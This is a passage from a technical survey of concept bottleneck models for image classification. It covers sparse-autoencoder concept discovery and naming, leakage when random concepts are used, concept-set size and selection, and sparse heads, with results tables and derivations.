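| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all images labelled | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| CBM, 340 images labelled | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
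| LaBo | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.27 |
| LF-CBM | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| VH-CBM with DINO | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

LF-CBM had the best label score on CelebA although its concept score was only 0.58. All the models used the datasets' own concept lists. LaBo normally uses much longer, generated lists, so the shorter lists probably explain part of its weak result on CUB.

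VH-CBM used human labels that LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM lacked, so its lead over them mainly reflects the value of those labels. The comparison with a CBM trained on the same number of labelled images is fairer, although that model learned its image features from scratch. VH-CBM's lead is smaller over linear classifiers that use the same pretrained features. It beat all the competitors in six of eight combinations of dataset and features, and was about level with the linear classifiers on CelebA and skin lesions with DINO features. Much of the gain therefore comes from good features and a few reliable labels, and a smaller part comes from the Gaussian process.

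CUB is again a favourable dataset for VH-CBM, because the labels for one cardinal are also correct for every other cardinal with similar features. Labels can't be shared this way between faces in CelebA, where VH-CBM's concept score stayed below that of the CBM with all its images labelled.

### How many model calls does each readout need?

The table gives the number of calls to the large model for N images and K concepts, assuming each detector prompt holds either all the phrases for a class or b phrases from the full list.

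| Readout | Calls to score N images | Calls for each new image after training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | N for images, K for phrases | 1 |
| Detector, phrases of the image's own class | N | 0 |
| Detector, all phrases | N·K/b | 0 |
| One yes-or-no question per concept | N·K | K, or 0 with a trained concept layer |
| One concept per grid of 25 images | N·K/25 | 0 |
| Written description | N | 1 |
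| Words from intermediate layers | N, after estimating J_ℓ | 1 |

CUB has 11,788 photographs and 112 concepts. Asking about each concept in each photograph separately takes about 1.3 million calls, while asking about one concept across a grid of 25 photographs takes about 53,000. A detector that receives only the phrases for each image's class needs 11,788 calls, one per image. Labelling only some of the images reduces the number further. De Santis and colleagues label at most about 1,000 images per concept, or 40 grids, however large the dataset is, which would take 4,480 calls for 112 concepts.

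Calls also differ in length. A yes-or-no score requires the probabilities for one token, while a description may run to hundreds of tokens. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues save work by storing and reusing the model's computation for the fixed opening of the prompt. Their prompt puts the adjective before the comment, so the model has to process the comment again for each adjective. If an image came first and the question last, all K questions could share the stored computation for the image. In a colour test by Frontera Del Valle, Qwen3-VL-4B named the colour of a square correctly 85.0% of the time using stored computation for the image and 84.4% with the image in the prompt, which suggests that reuse need not reduce accuracy.

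## Can concepts be found in a model's own features and named afterwards?

A concept list chosen in advance may include concepts that the backbone's features cannot detect, and may omit patterns that the backbone uses. Bottom-up systems are designed to avoid both problems by first finding recurring patterns in the features and then naming them.

### Learning a dictionary of features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which encodes a feature vector z as the activations u of many units and rebuilds it from them:

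ẑ = W_Dᵀu + b_D

Row j of W_D is the dictionary vector d_j of unit j, so apart from the constant b_D, ẑ is a sum of dictionary vectors weighted by the activations. Training minimises the average over images of

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j u_j

SpLiCE solves a similar problem with a fixed dictionary of phrase vectors, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary from the data.

The penalty that keeps most activations at zero also shrinks the rest. Suppose two dictionary vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and z contains 0.8 of the first and 0.5 of the second. With λ = 0.2, activations of 0.7 and 0.4 give the lowest loss. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this shrinkage as a drawback. A common alternative keeps only the k largest activations, but k is the same for plain and cluttered images.

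The penalty can also keep the unit for a general concept at zero when a more specific concept is present. For example, the features of a cardinal might be the sum of a "bird" direction and a "red" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. Separate units for the two would need activations that add up to 2, but a single "red bird" unit pointing halfway between them would need only 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by leaving the "bird" unit at zero for red birds. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this effect in a toy experiment with 20 known features, where the unit for a general feature stayed inactive when the unit for one of its special cases was active. A CBM built on such units could give a cardinal a "bird" score of zero.

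A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, discourages this. Its loss adds up the losses of several nested SAEs, each of which uses only the first m units:

L = Σ_m ( ‖z − ẑ_m‖² + λ Σ_{j≤m} u_j )

The smallest SAE has too few units to represent every special case, so the first units have to capture general concepts. Later units can add detail.

### Names from nearby words

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a CBM called DN-CBM from an SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors. The training images came from CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, but the SAE did not use the captions. Because CLIP places images and words in one space, the team could compare each dictionary vector with words directly:

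name(j) = the word v with the highest cos(d_j, t_v)

Here t_v is CLIP's text vector for v, one of the 20,000 most common English words. The activations u_j are the concept scores. The team froze the SAE and trained a new sparse linear head for each dataset, so every task uses the same concepts.

With one CLIP backbone, DN-CBM reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for LaBo and 80.2% for a linear probe. This accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. When Alshami and colleagues ran DN-CBM on CUB, a photograph activated 615 of its 6,144 units on average. CLIP's vector had only 768 numbers, so the active units could preserve most of its content regardless of how they were named.

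Rao and colleagues tested the names by asking 22 people to rate 15 SAE units and nine raw CLIP features. For each, participants saw 12 images that activated it strongly and judged whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The SAE units scored higher than the CLIP features for consistency. Scores were lower when a unit's dictionary vector was a poor match for its word, and some of these units had no recognisable theme. They still received names because the method uses the nearest word to each vector, however poor the match.

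A unit's name also depends on which words are in the vocabulary. One unit responded to arch bridges and another to suspension bridges, but both were named "bridges". Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary produced more exact names. Without the word for bridges, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds.

Roughly correct names can still help a user repair a model. In one training set, land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so a model could learn the background instead of the bird. Rao and colleagues limited DN-CBM to five units per class and then removed the units whose names did not refer to birds, such as "forest" and "beach". On test images with mixed backgrounds, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. Removing bird units such as "sparrow" and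 "gull" instead reduced overall accuracy to 60.8%.

These are broad categories. The team found no units for fine details such as the bird parts in CUB, and attributes this to the size and content of CC3M.

### Treating a name as a hypothesis

A unit can help the head classify an image correctly even if the unit's name is wrong. When De Santis and colleagues applied DN-CBM to skin lesions, the model correctly identified one melanoma using units named "magnesium" and "ted". Their model, Mechanistic CBM, changes where the units come from, how they are named and what the head receives.

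The process starts with a classifier that already performs the task, such as an ordinary network for bird species. The SAE learns from that classifier's features, so its units should reflect patterns the classifier uses. The team then removes units that are rarely active, checking that the classifier still works with the rebuilt features. If L(z) is the classifier's loss with its own features, L(ẑ) its loss with the rebuilt ones and L(0) its loss with all features set to zero, the recovered share is

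1 − (L(ẑ) − L(z)) / (L(0) − L(z))

The team allows the removal of units to lower this share by only about one percentage point. On ImageNet it was still 97.6% afterwards.

GPT-4.1 names each unit from ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, which helps GPT-4.1 notice small differences. The prompt forbids class names. Merging near-identical names left 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. The highlighting sometimes misled GPT-4.1, which gave some units for moles names about skin tone, probably because the highlighted region was the skin around the mole.

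De Santis and colleagues call a concept name "only a hypothesis" about its unit, so they do not pass the unit's activation to the head. Instead, GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, half of which activate the unit, and a new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the classifier's features. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives the name "black mask across eyes" to a unit that responds only to great grey shrikes. A masked bird of another species would not activate the unit, but its correct label would be "present". Training on such labels makes the score depend more on the mask and less on the species. The new score's accuracy still depends on the labels, and GPT-4.1 agreed with CUB's crowdworkers on only about 70% of attributes.

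Units with several meanings could make the labels worse, because the 25 examples in the labelling prompt are images that activate the unit. The team tested this on CUB by replacing five of the 25 examples with images of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of images that showed only the second attribute, compared with 19.8% of other negative images. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real unit may mix its meanings more evenly than the 20-to-5 split in this test.

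On CUB test images, the new concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.90 (0.5 is chance). A version of VLG-CBM that checked every phrase in every image reached 0.62 on its own labels. Part of this gap is probably because Mechanistic CBM labels images that activate a unit strongly or not at all, which should be easier to tell apart. When InternVL3.5, a model with downloadable weights, replaced GPT-4.1, it gave more generic names, which merged into 195 concepts, and the area fell to 0.74.

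Mechanistic CBM works with any backbone that produces feature vectors, including a medical classifier with no text encoder. DN-CBM needs CLIP because it uses CLIP's text vectors to name its concepts. Mechanistic CBM was also far more accurate than DN-CBM when about five concepts contributed to each prediction, but it had the advantage of backbones trained on the task itself.

### Image regions as concepts

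*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) finds concepts without training an SAE on a large set of images. It takes 50 training images per class (all training images for CUB) and uses a segmentation model such as SAM2 to cut out regions, which may show a whole bird or only its legs. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the crops into clusters, usually 2,048 of them. The centre c_j of each cluster is a concept. An image's score for that concept is the projection of the image's features onto c_j, as in a post-hoc CBM.

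Names are optional in DCBM because a user can look at a concept's image crops to see what it means. DCBM names each concept with the common English word whose text vector is nearest to the concept's own vector. It named one concept for a hockey scene "thirds", which the DCBM team links to the game's three periods. The team advises users to trust the crops more than the names.

The table compares accuracy with the same CLIP backbone. Rao and colleagues did not report a CUB result for DN-CBM.

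| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.9% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| DN-CBM | 83.6% | 55.6% | | 98.1% | 86.0% |
| DCBM with SAM2 | 77.9% | 52.1% | 81.8% | 97.7% | 85.4% |

DCBM is almost six points less accurate than DN-CBM on ImageNet, but its error rate rose less when the kind of image changed. On 200 ImageNet classes, DCBM's error rate rose from 21.1% for photographs to 48.5% for paintings, embroidery and other renditions, while DN-CBM's rose from 16.4% to 55.2%.

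Although each concept starts as a region of an image, its score comes from the whole image. DCBM correctly classified a picture of an ambulance, but the second most important concept was a stethoscope, which was not in the picture. Prasse and colleagues placed each test image in a grid with three others and measured how much of the evidence for its main concepts lay in its own quarter. The average was 65% on Places365 and 34% on CUB, compared with 25% expected by chance. They point out that different birds share many features, so the other quarters may contain the same concept.

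### Discarding poor units and adding chosen ones

If a unit named "bread" represents bread, activating it should make a model that uses these features describe bread. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues tested this on a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 units, trained on CLIP features, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They named the units with CLIP-Dissect and used the strength of the match between each unit and its name as an interpretability score. To measure steerability, they set one unit to a high value and asked LLaVA, a multimodal language model that receives CLIP's features, to describe a blank white image in one word. The steerability score is the similarity between that word and the unit's name.

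Only 18.8% of the units scored above average on both measures, and the team concludes that most SAE units are of little use for explanation or control. However, the threshold is relative. Since 38.7% of units were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability, about 17% would be above average on both even if the two properties were unrelated. The result is therefore better evidence that the two properties are weakly related than that few units are good.

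The units also missed many concepts. They matched 96% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% of 4,729 concepts that a language model had written for ImageNet. The SAE was trained on ImageNet images, so even a large dictionary trained on the right images can lack concepts that a user wants.

The team's concept bottleneck SAE keeps about 30,000 units with the highest combined scores and adds a unit for each concept on a user's list that the kept units do not cover. Training the added units has three objectives:

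- The kept and added units together must rebuild the original features, since discarding units makes reconstruction less accurate.
- Each added unit must match CLIP's scores for its phrase across images, using the cubed cosine loss from LF-CBM.
- When the rebuilt features pass through the concept encoder again, the resulting scores must still match CLIP's. This trains the decoder to write each concept into the features in a form that the encoder can detect.

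Interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average across two versions of LLaVA and the image generator UnCLIP. These are relative gains on low scores. In the first LLaVA version, interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The kept units alone scored 0.238 for interpretability and 0.252 for steerability, so nearly all the improvement came from discarding units that scored badly on these same measures. The added units were more interpretable than the kept ones, at 0.323, but less steerable, at 0.219. Some kept units still had the wrong effect, such as one named "toiletries" that made LLaVA answer "strawberry".

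Kulkarni and colleagues tested steering and not classification, so their results do not show whether the method would make a CBM more accurate.

### How many things does one unit respond to?

No single name fits a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Alshami and colleagues measured how common such units are in the part of CBM-Bench that covers models without concept labels. They tested DN-CBM, DCBM, MSAE, CFM and SALF-CBM. MSAE and CFM use Matryoshka SAEs, while SALF-CBM uses CLIP to train a concept layer that also records location. The main datasets were CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The last two contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects with their parts outlined.

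Semantic coherence measures whether a concept depends on similar-looking evidence in different images. For each image, an attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to the concept's score. Averaging the pixels' features from DINOv2, a separate image network, with these contributions as weights gives one vector e_i per image. Coherence is the average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of images. It was low for all five models, and lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where the concepts cover small areas. MSAE had the highest average, but its units ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent.

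Two further measures look for mixed meanings in the 15 images with the highest scores for each concept. In the language-based one, a multimodal model describes the relevant region of each image in short phrases. If q_a is the share of descriptions with meaning a, and there are n meanings, the score is

−(1 / log n) Σ_a q_a log q_a

which is higher when the descriptions spread more evenly over different meanings. The vision-based measure skips the descriptions and sorts the 15 DINOv2 vectors into two to six clusters. It counts a concept as mixed if the clusters are clearly separate, and reports the share of such concepts.

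The language-based measure rated the Matryoshka models, MSAE and CFM, among the most mixed, but the vision-based measure rated them the least mixed on all three datasets. Alshami and colleagues favour the vision-based result, which is consistent with earlier user studies of these models. They argue that a language model can give one name to things that look different, miss fine visual details, and make mistakes because of how the regions are cut out. When they replaced DINOv2 with two other image networks, the ranking stayed the same at low thresholds for cluster separation, but some ranks changed at higher thresholds.

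They also applied the vision-based measure and coherence to 5,000 everyday scenes from COCO:

| Model | Concepts with mixed visual meanings | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| DCBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

MSAE and DN-CBM are the closest comparison because both have 6,144 units and use CLIP backbones of the same size. MSAE did much better on both measures. Its nested training may not be the only reason, since MSAE activates just 256 units per image and so has fewer weak activations to lower its coherence. DCBM and SALF-CBM are at a further disadvantage on coherence because they score every concept in every image, even when the concept is absent.

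DCBM's position in the table also suggests a weakness in the vision-based measure. If a concept's 15 images have nothing in common, they may not form clear clusters, and the measure would then not count the concept as mixed. DCBM could therefore have both a low share of mixed concepts and low coherence.

Alshami and colleagues checked the two measures against human judgement by showing 45 people highlighted image regions for 60 concepts and asking how mixed each concept was. The participants agreed with one another fairly well. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.513 with the vision-based measure and 0.175 with the language-based one, but the team did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The study supports using the vision-based measure to compare models, though a correlation of about 0.5 is too weak for it to replace human inspection of individual concepts.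 The study also did not test the concepts' names, so a concept that participants found consistent could still be misnamed.

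## How does accuracy change with the size of the concept set?

A CBM usually becomes more accurate as K, the number of concepts, grows. One possible reason is that a longer list describes the images more fully. But a longer list also gives the head more input scores, which can improve accuracy even when the concepts are meaningless.

### Random phrases as concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this with CLIP's direct similarity scores and a linear head. They compared phrases from GPT-3, which they asked for useful visual features of each class, with phrases made of one to five random English words. The table gives accuracy with four phrases and with 512.

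| Dataset | Random, K = 4 | GPT-3, K = 4 | Random, K = 512 | GPT-3, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

With 512 phrases, the GPT-3 set led by less than three points on CUB and by less than one point on the other four datasets. On CUB, halving the random phrases to 256 had little effect on accuracy, but it fell sharply with only 64.

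The team also tried phrases that pair a random colour with the word "wings", such as "red wings". These did worse than random words when K was large and better when K was small. Their vectors are similar, so each extra phrase adds little new information. But wing colour helps tell birds apart, which matters when there are only a few concepts.

### Selecting a small set

If most of the 512 phrases are redundant, a much smaller set might do nearly as well. Yan and colleagues search for one in two stages. They first treat the K concepts as unknown vectors e_1, …, e_K in CLIP's space and train these vectors together with a linear classifier on the class labels. Because the trained vectors could end up far from any real phrase, the loss includes a penalty on their distance from the phrase vectors:

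L = L_class + (λ/K) Σ_j √((e_j − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e_j − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the phrase vectors and S is their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where real phrases vary little. In the second stage, the method replaces each trained vector with the nearest phrase not already chosen, then trains a linear head on CLIP's scores for the chosen phrases.

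They compared the search with simpler ways of choosing from the same GPT-3 phrases:

| Selection method | CUB, K = 8 | CUB, K = 32 | CIFAR-100, K = 8 | CIFAR-100, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average similarity to the images | 4.7% | 18.0% | 26.8% | 62.8% |
| Random choice | 7.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% | 64.3% |
| Phrases nearest to cluster centres | 16.8% | 32.8% | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| Search with class labels | 31.7% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 66.3% |

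The choice of phrases made a large difference to accuracy on CUB, where most generated phrases don't distinguish one species from another. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with 32 randomly chosen phrases was only two points lower than with phrases chosen by the search.

Selection also complicates the comparison at K = 4, because the team chose the GPT-3 phrases using class labels but appears to have drawn the random phrases without any search. Some of the GPT-3 set's lead may come from the search rather than from what the phrases mean. Meaning still seems to matter at small K. When the team asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features instead of useful ones, accuracy on CUB with eight concepts fell from 31.7% to 19.6%.

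The 16 phrases that the search selected for CUB gave 48.6% accuracy, slightly more than the 47.4% from all 312 human attributes. But the human attributes had noisy yes-or-no labels from crowdworkers, while the phrases had real-valued CLIP scores. When CLIP scored the 312 attributes instead, accuracy rose to 52.6%, so the first comparison doesn't show that 16 phrases describe birds as fully as 312 attributes. The selected phrases are also repetitive, with six of the 32 chosen for CUB mentioning a white throat.

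Shi and colleagues include this method in their comparison as LM4CV. Its head is dense (every class uses every concept), so the limit of five concepts per class reduced K, the total number of concepts, to five.

### Why enough random concepts preserve accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose a backbone produces d features z with covariance matrix Σ, and a linear classifier on those features computes a class total w · z + b. A random readout computes K concept scores as W_c z, where every entry of W_c is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The best linear head on these scores approximates the original total with an expected squared error of

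E(K) ≤ λmax (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² if K < d, and E(K) = 0 if K ≥ d

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of the features in their most variable direction.

The proof has three steps:

1. Each concept score measures the features along one random direction. A linear head adds up these scores with weights, so its effective weight vector w′ can be any combination of the K directions.
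2. The head's constant term removes any average difference between the two totals. The remaining error is the variance of (w − w′) · z, which is at most λmax ‖w − w′‖². The part of w that lies outside the span of the K directions therefore sets the bound on the error.
3. Normally distributed directions favour no orientation. On average, K of them capture a share K/d of the squared length of w and miss the remaining 1 − K/d. Once K reaches d, they span the whole space with probability 1 and miss nothing.

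For example, let d = 2 and w = (3, 1), which has a squared length of 10. If the only concept direction is (1, 1), the closest the head can get to w is (2, 2). The error is (1, −1), which has a squared length of 2. A single random direction leaves a squared error of 5 on average. With a second direction, (1, −1), the head recovers w exactly, since 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 1).

The version of CLIP that Yan and colleagues used has 512 features, so the factor 1 − K/d is 0.875 for 64 concepts, 0.5 for 256 and 0 for 512. These values fit the sharp drop in accuracy at 64 concepts and the near-tie at 512. At 256, accuracy fell less than a factor of 0.5 might suggest. The bound is calculated as if every direction varied as much as the most variable one, so the actual error can be much smaller. A classifier is also correct whenever the right class has the highest total, and moderate errors in the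 totals often don't change which class that is.

The theorem assumes that the readout and head are both linear, that the features vary in all d directions, and that the head can use every concept and has the best possible weights. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a sparse head, and a head trained on few images may fall short of the best weights. Phrase vectors from CLIP are not normally distributed, which is why phrases about wings lose information that random words keep. However, the exact result at K = d needs only d linearly independent directions, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

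Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer than d concepts can be enough. The features of a trained network often vary in far fewer than d directions. If they lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly. Let U be a matrix whose columns span that subspace, P the random readout, and σ a one-to-one function such as tanh that the model applies to the scores. The features are then

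z = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(c)

where † denotes the pseudoinverse. If 512 features varied in only 100 directions, 100 random concepts would preserve everything. For features on a curved surface, a related result says that enough random projections preserve the distances between images, though the head may then have to be nonlinear to use them.

The team also tested random readouts on CIFAR-100. As the readouts grew larger, their accuracy rose towards that of the same network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs, LF-CBMs and VLG-CBMs with commonly used concept lists were only marginally more accurate than random readouts of the same size.

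In these results, accuracy depends on how many concept scores each decision can use. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tests this with a hierarchy of small bottlenecks, each with its own share of the concepts. With 60 random concepts in total on CIFAR-10, removing some nodes increased accuracy because each remaining node had more concepts to use.

### When two linear layers collapse into one

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related problem. If the readout multiplies the features by a matrix W_c and the head multiplies the scores by W_F, the class totals are

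W_F(W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z = W z

A single matrix W computes the same function, so the model is equivalent to a linear classifier on the backbone's features. LF-CBM has this structure. The behaviour of such a model is independent of its concept set only when the concept directions cover everything the classifier needs, so Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that it is independent doesn't always hold. With four concepts, W is limited to combinations of four directions, and the experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

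With thousands of concepts, the limit largely disappears. Tapli and colleagues trained linear CBMs with a ResNet-50 backbone on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One concept set consisted of 2,500 random strings such as "gsankm", which is more than the 2,048 features ResNet-50 produces. Another consisted of words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, including "magistrate" and "mancipatio". The image-text model SAIL supplied the target scores. Both sets gave more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe.

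Their remedy is to put a nonlinear step inside the readout:

ĉ = W_2 ReLU(W_1 z)

The readout and head layers can then no longer merge into one matrix. Making the model nonlinear lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3% with relevant concepts from GPT-3, and an additional training loss recovered about three points. Replacing these concepts with random strings lowered the nonlinear model's accuracy by about 25 points and made it vary more between training runs, but hardly changed the linear model's accuracy.

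After a drop of 25 points from about 85%, accuracy is still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Random strings don't describe anything in a photograph, so this remaining accuracy is leakage. Park shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains the model and also counts any accuracy above chance as leakage.

The leakage remains because the nonlinear step changes how the model computes its scores but not the information they contain. SAIL's similarity between a photograph and "gsankm" is meaningless as a description, but it varies from image to image. 2,500 such similarities can preserve much of the information in SAIL's image vector, and the readout learns to reproduce them. Schmalwasser and colleagues' formula also allows a nonlinear function, as long as it is one-to-one.

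Part of the 25-point drop may reflect poor training rather than a greater dependence on meaning, because scores for random strings could be harder for the readout to predict. The remedy makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but high accuracy still doesn't show that the concepts are relevant.

### Judging a concept set before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a test that needs no trained CBM. It assumes that a relevant concept set will produce a few high scores for each image, while an irrelevant one will produce many similar scores. An image-text model scores every concept, and the method standardises the scores and keeps the 100 highest for each image. A softmax turns these into proportions p_j that sum to 1, and the entropy is

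H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

H ranges from 0, when a single concept has all the weight, to log 100 (about 4.61), when all 100 proportions are equal. A second version averages the scores over each class before taking the 100 highest, so it measures how well the concepts describe classes rather than single images.

With SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to an even spread over about 39 concepts, and 4.50 to an even spread over about 90. The gap was smaller on CUB, where the average entropy was 4.31 for human attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms.

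The score is much less reliable with other image-text models. With CLIP, Roman law terms had lower (better) entropy than relevant concepts on both CUB (4.42 versus 4.46) and Places365 (4.47 versus 4.48). Across three datasets and four image-text models, Roman law terms scored better in four of the 12 comparisons. Tapli and colleagues recommend judging concept sets separately for each image-text model, but that wouldn't help a user whose model ranks the sets in the wrong order.

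Their test of using entropy to clean up a concept set is also weak. They mixed CUB attributes with random words, which made up 25% of the set, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered entropy the most. Random words made up 17.9% of the removed concepts, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Random removal should have given about 25%, so it is unclear how to interpret either number.

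Entropy measures only how concentrated the scores are, so it would not detect a "tail" score that depends on the kind of animal rather than on whether a tail is visible.

### How many concepts are enough?

Gong and colleagues averaged PCBM-ReD's accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. It was already reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly levelled off at 300. They also report that the number of concepts needed doesn't depend on the number of classes.

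Their selection method gives one reason why this could be so. It looks for the set of concepts that best rebuilds the image vectors v_i:

minimise Σ_i min_β ‖v_i − T_S β‖²

Here the columns of T_S are the vectors of the selected phrases. The algorithm adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that reduces the total error most, and skips any phrase whose vector is a linear combination of those already chosen. It never uses class labels, so the number of concepts needed for a given reconstruction error depends on the images and CLIP, not on the number of classes.

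Accuracy can still depend on the task. Two bird species may differ only in a direction that accounts for little of the variation between images, and the algorithm would add that direction late. An average over three datasets could hide this dependence on the task. The levelling-off at 300 also doesn't describe the model behind the main results. For that model, the team chose the number of nonzero concept scores per image through a search that started at 650, in a CLIP space with 768 dimensions. With 650 nonzero scores, the concepts can rebuild nearly the whole image vector, regardless of what they are named.

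Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, found that the number of concepts needed varies widely between tasks. They start with the units of a sparse autoencoder and an uninterpretable classifier, called the teacher. At each step they fit the teacher's outputs Y for all images using the concepts chosen so far, and calculate what is left over, R = Y − ĈŴ. Ĉ contains the chosen concepts' scores plus a constant column, and Ŵ contains the best-fitting weights. The next concept is the one with the highest value of

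‖c_jᵀ R‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the scores of concept j across all images. After the first step, the method considers only concepts that are active in image regions the teacher uses and the current model overlooks. The final head trains with randomly shortened versions of the ordered list, so a single model can make predictions with any number of concepts from the start of the list.

On three subsets of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes, the model needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy. On a skin-lesion task with seven classes, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The number of classes therefore doesn't reliably predict the K needed for a task, which partly supports Gong and colleagues, but K still varies between tasks. Stammer and colleagues attribute the high number for skin lesions to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak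 teacher.

They also compared their selection method with choosing units at random. Averaged over the image datasets, the full method used 145 concepts and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher, while random selection used 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate. As in the CIFAR-100 results from Yan and colleagues, careful selection mainly made the set smaller. This helps in practice because a person can check a few dozen concept names but not thousands.

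### When more concepts make predictions worse

A larger concept set improves accuracy only if the head tolerates errors in individual concepts. In their work on mixtures of readable formulas, De Santis and colleagues trained several kinds of CBM on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with the number of concepts for models with linear or similarly flexible heads, but fell for models whose heads use Boolean rules, such as "crest and red breast and not black wing".

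A linear head adds up weighted concept scores, so one wrong score may change the total only slightly, whereas a single error can make a Boolean rule fail. If each concept is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a rule that requires ten correct concepts works 74% of the time, and one that requires 50 works only 22% of the time.

### Reading an accuracy curve

If accuracy rises with the number of concepts K, the added scores contain information that the head can use. That information may not be what the concept names describe, because accuracy also rises when the added concepts are random. If accuracy stays flat, further concepts add little for that head and dataset, but the concepts already in the set may still be meaningless.

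A more useful comparison is between named and random concepts at the same K, with the same head, training and selection method. The difference is easiest to see when K is well below the number of directions in which the features vary. On Stanford Cars, GPT-3 phrases gave accuracy more than eight points higher than random phrases with four concepts, but almost no higher with 512.

A small concept set can also leak if its training labels depend on the class, as VLG-CBM's do. De Santis and colleagues, who built Mechanistic CBM, replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with random text without changing the number of concepts or their assignment to classes. In several of their examples, the model predicted the class correctly from just one or two random concepts.

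## How many concepts should one prediction use?

A CBM with thousands of concepts can still base each prediction on a few of them. Designs usually do this by setting most of the head's weights to zero, which gives each class a short list of concepts. Others choose a short list for each image.

### Sparse heads

Srivastava and colleagues train VLG-CBM's head by minimising

L_class + λ [ (1 − α)·½‖W‖₂² + α‖W‖₁ ]

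Here ‖W‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of its two parts. Statisticians call this combination the elastic net.

The absolute-value part produces the zeros. Suppose that a weight's best value without a penalty is a, and that the loss rises as ½(w − a)² when the weight moves away from a. With the penalty, the best value is

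w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.99, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.50 and a weight of 0.4 becomes exactly 0. With only the squared penalty (α = 0), the weight of 0.4 shrinks to 0.27, and its concept remains in the explanation.

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of surviving weights per class. A sparse version of the red-bird model might have these invented weights:

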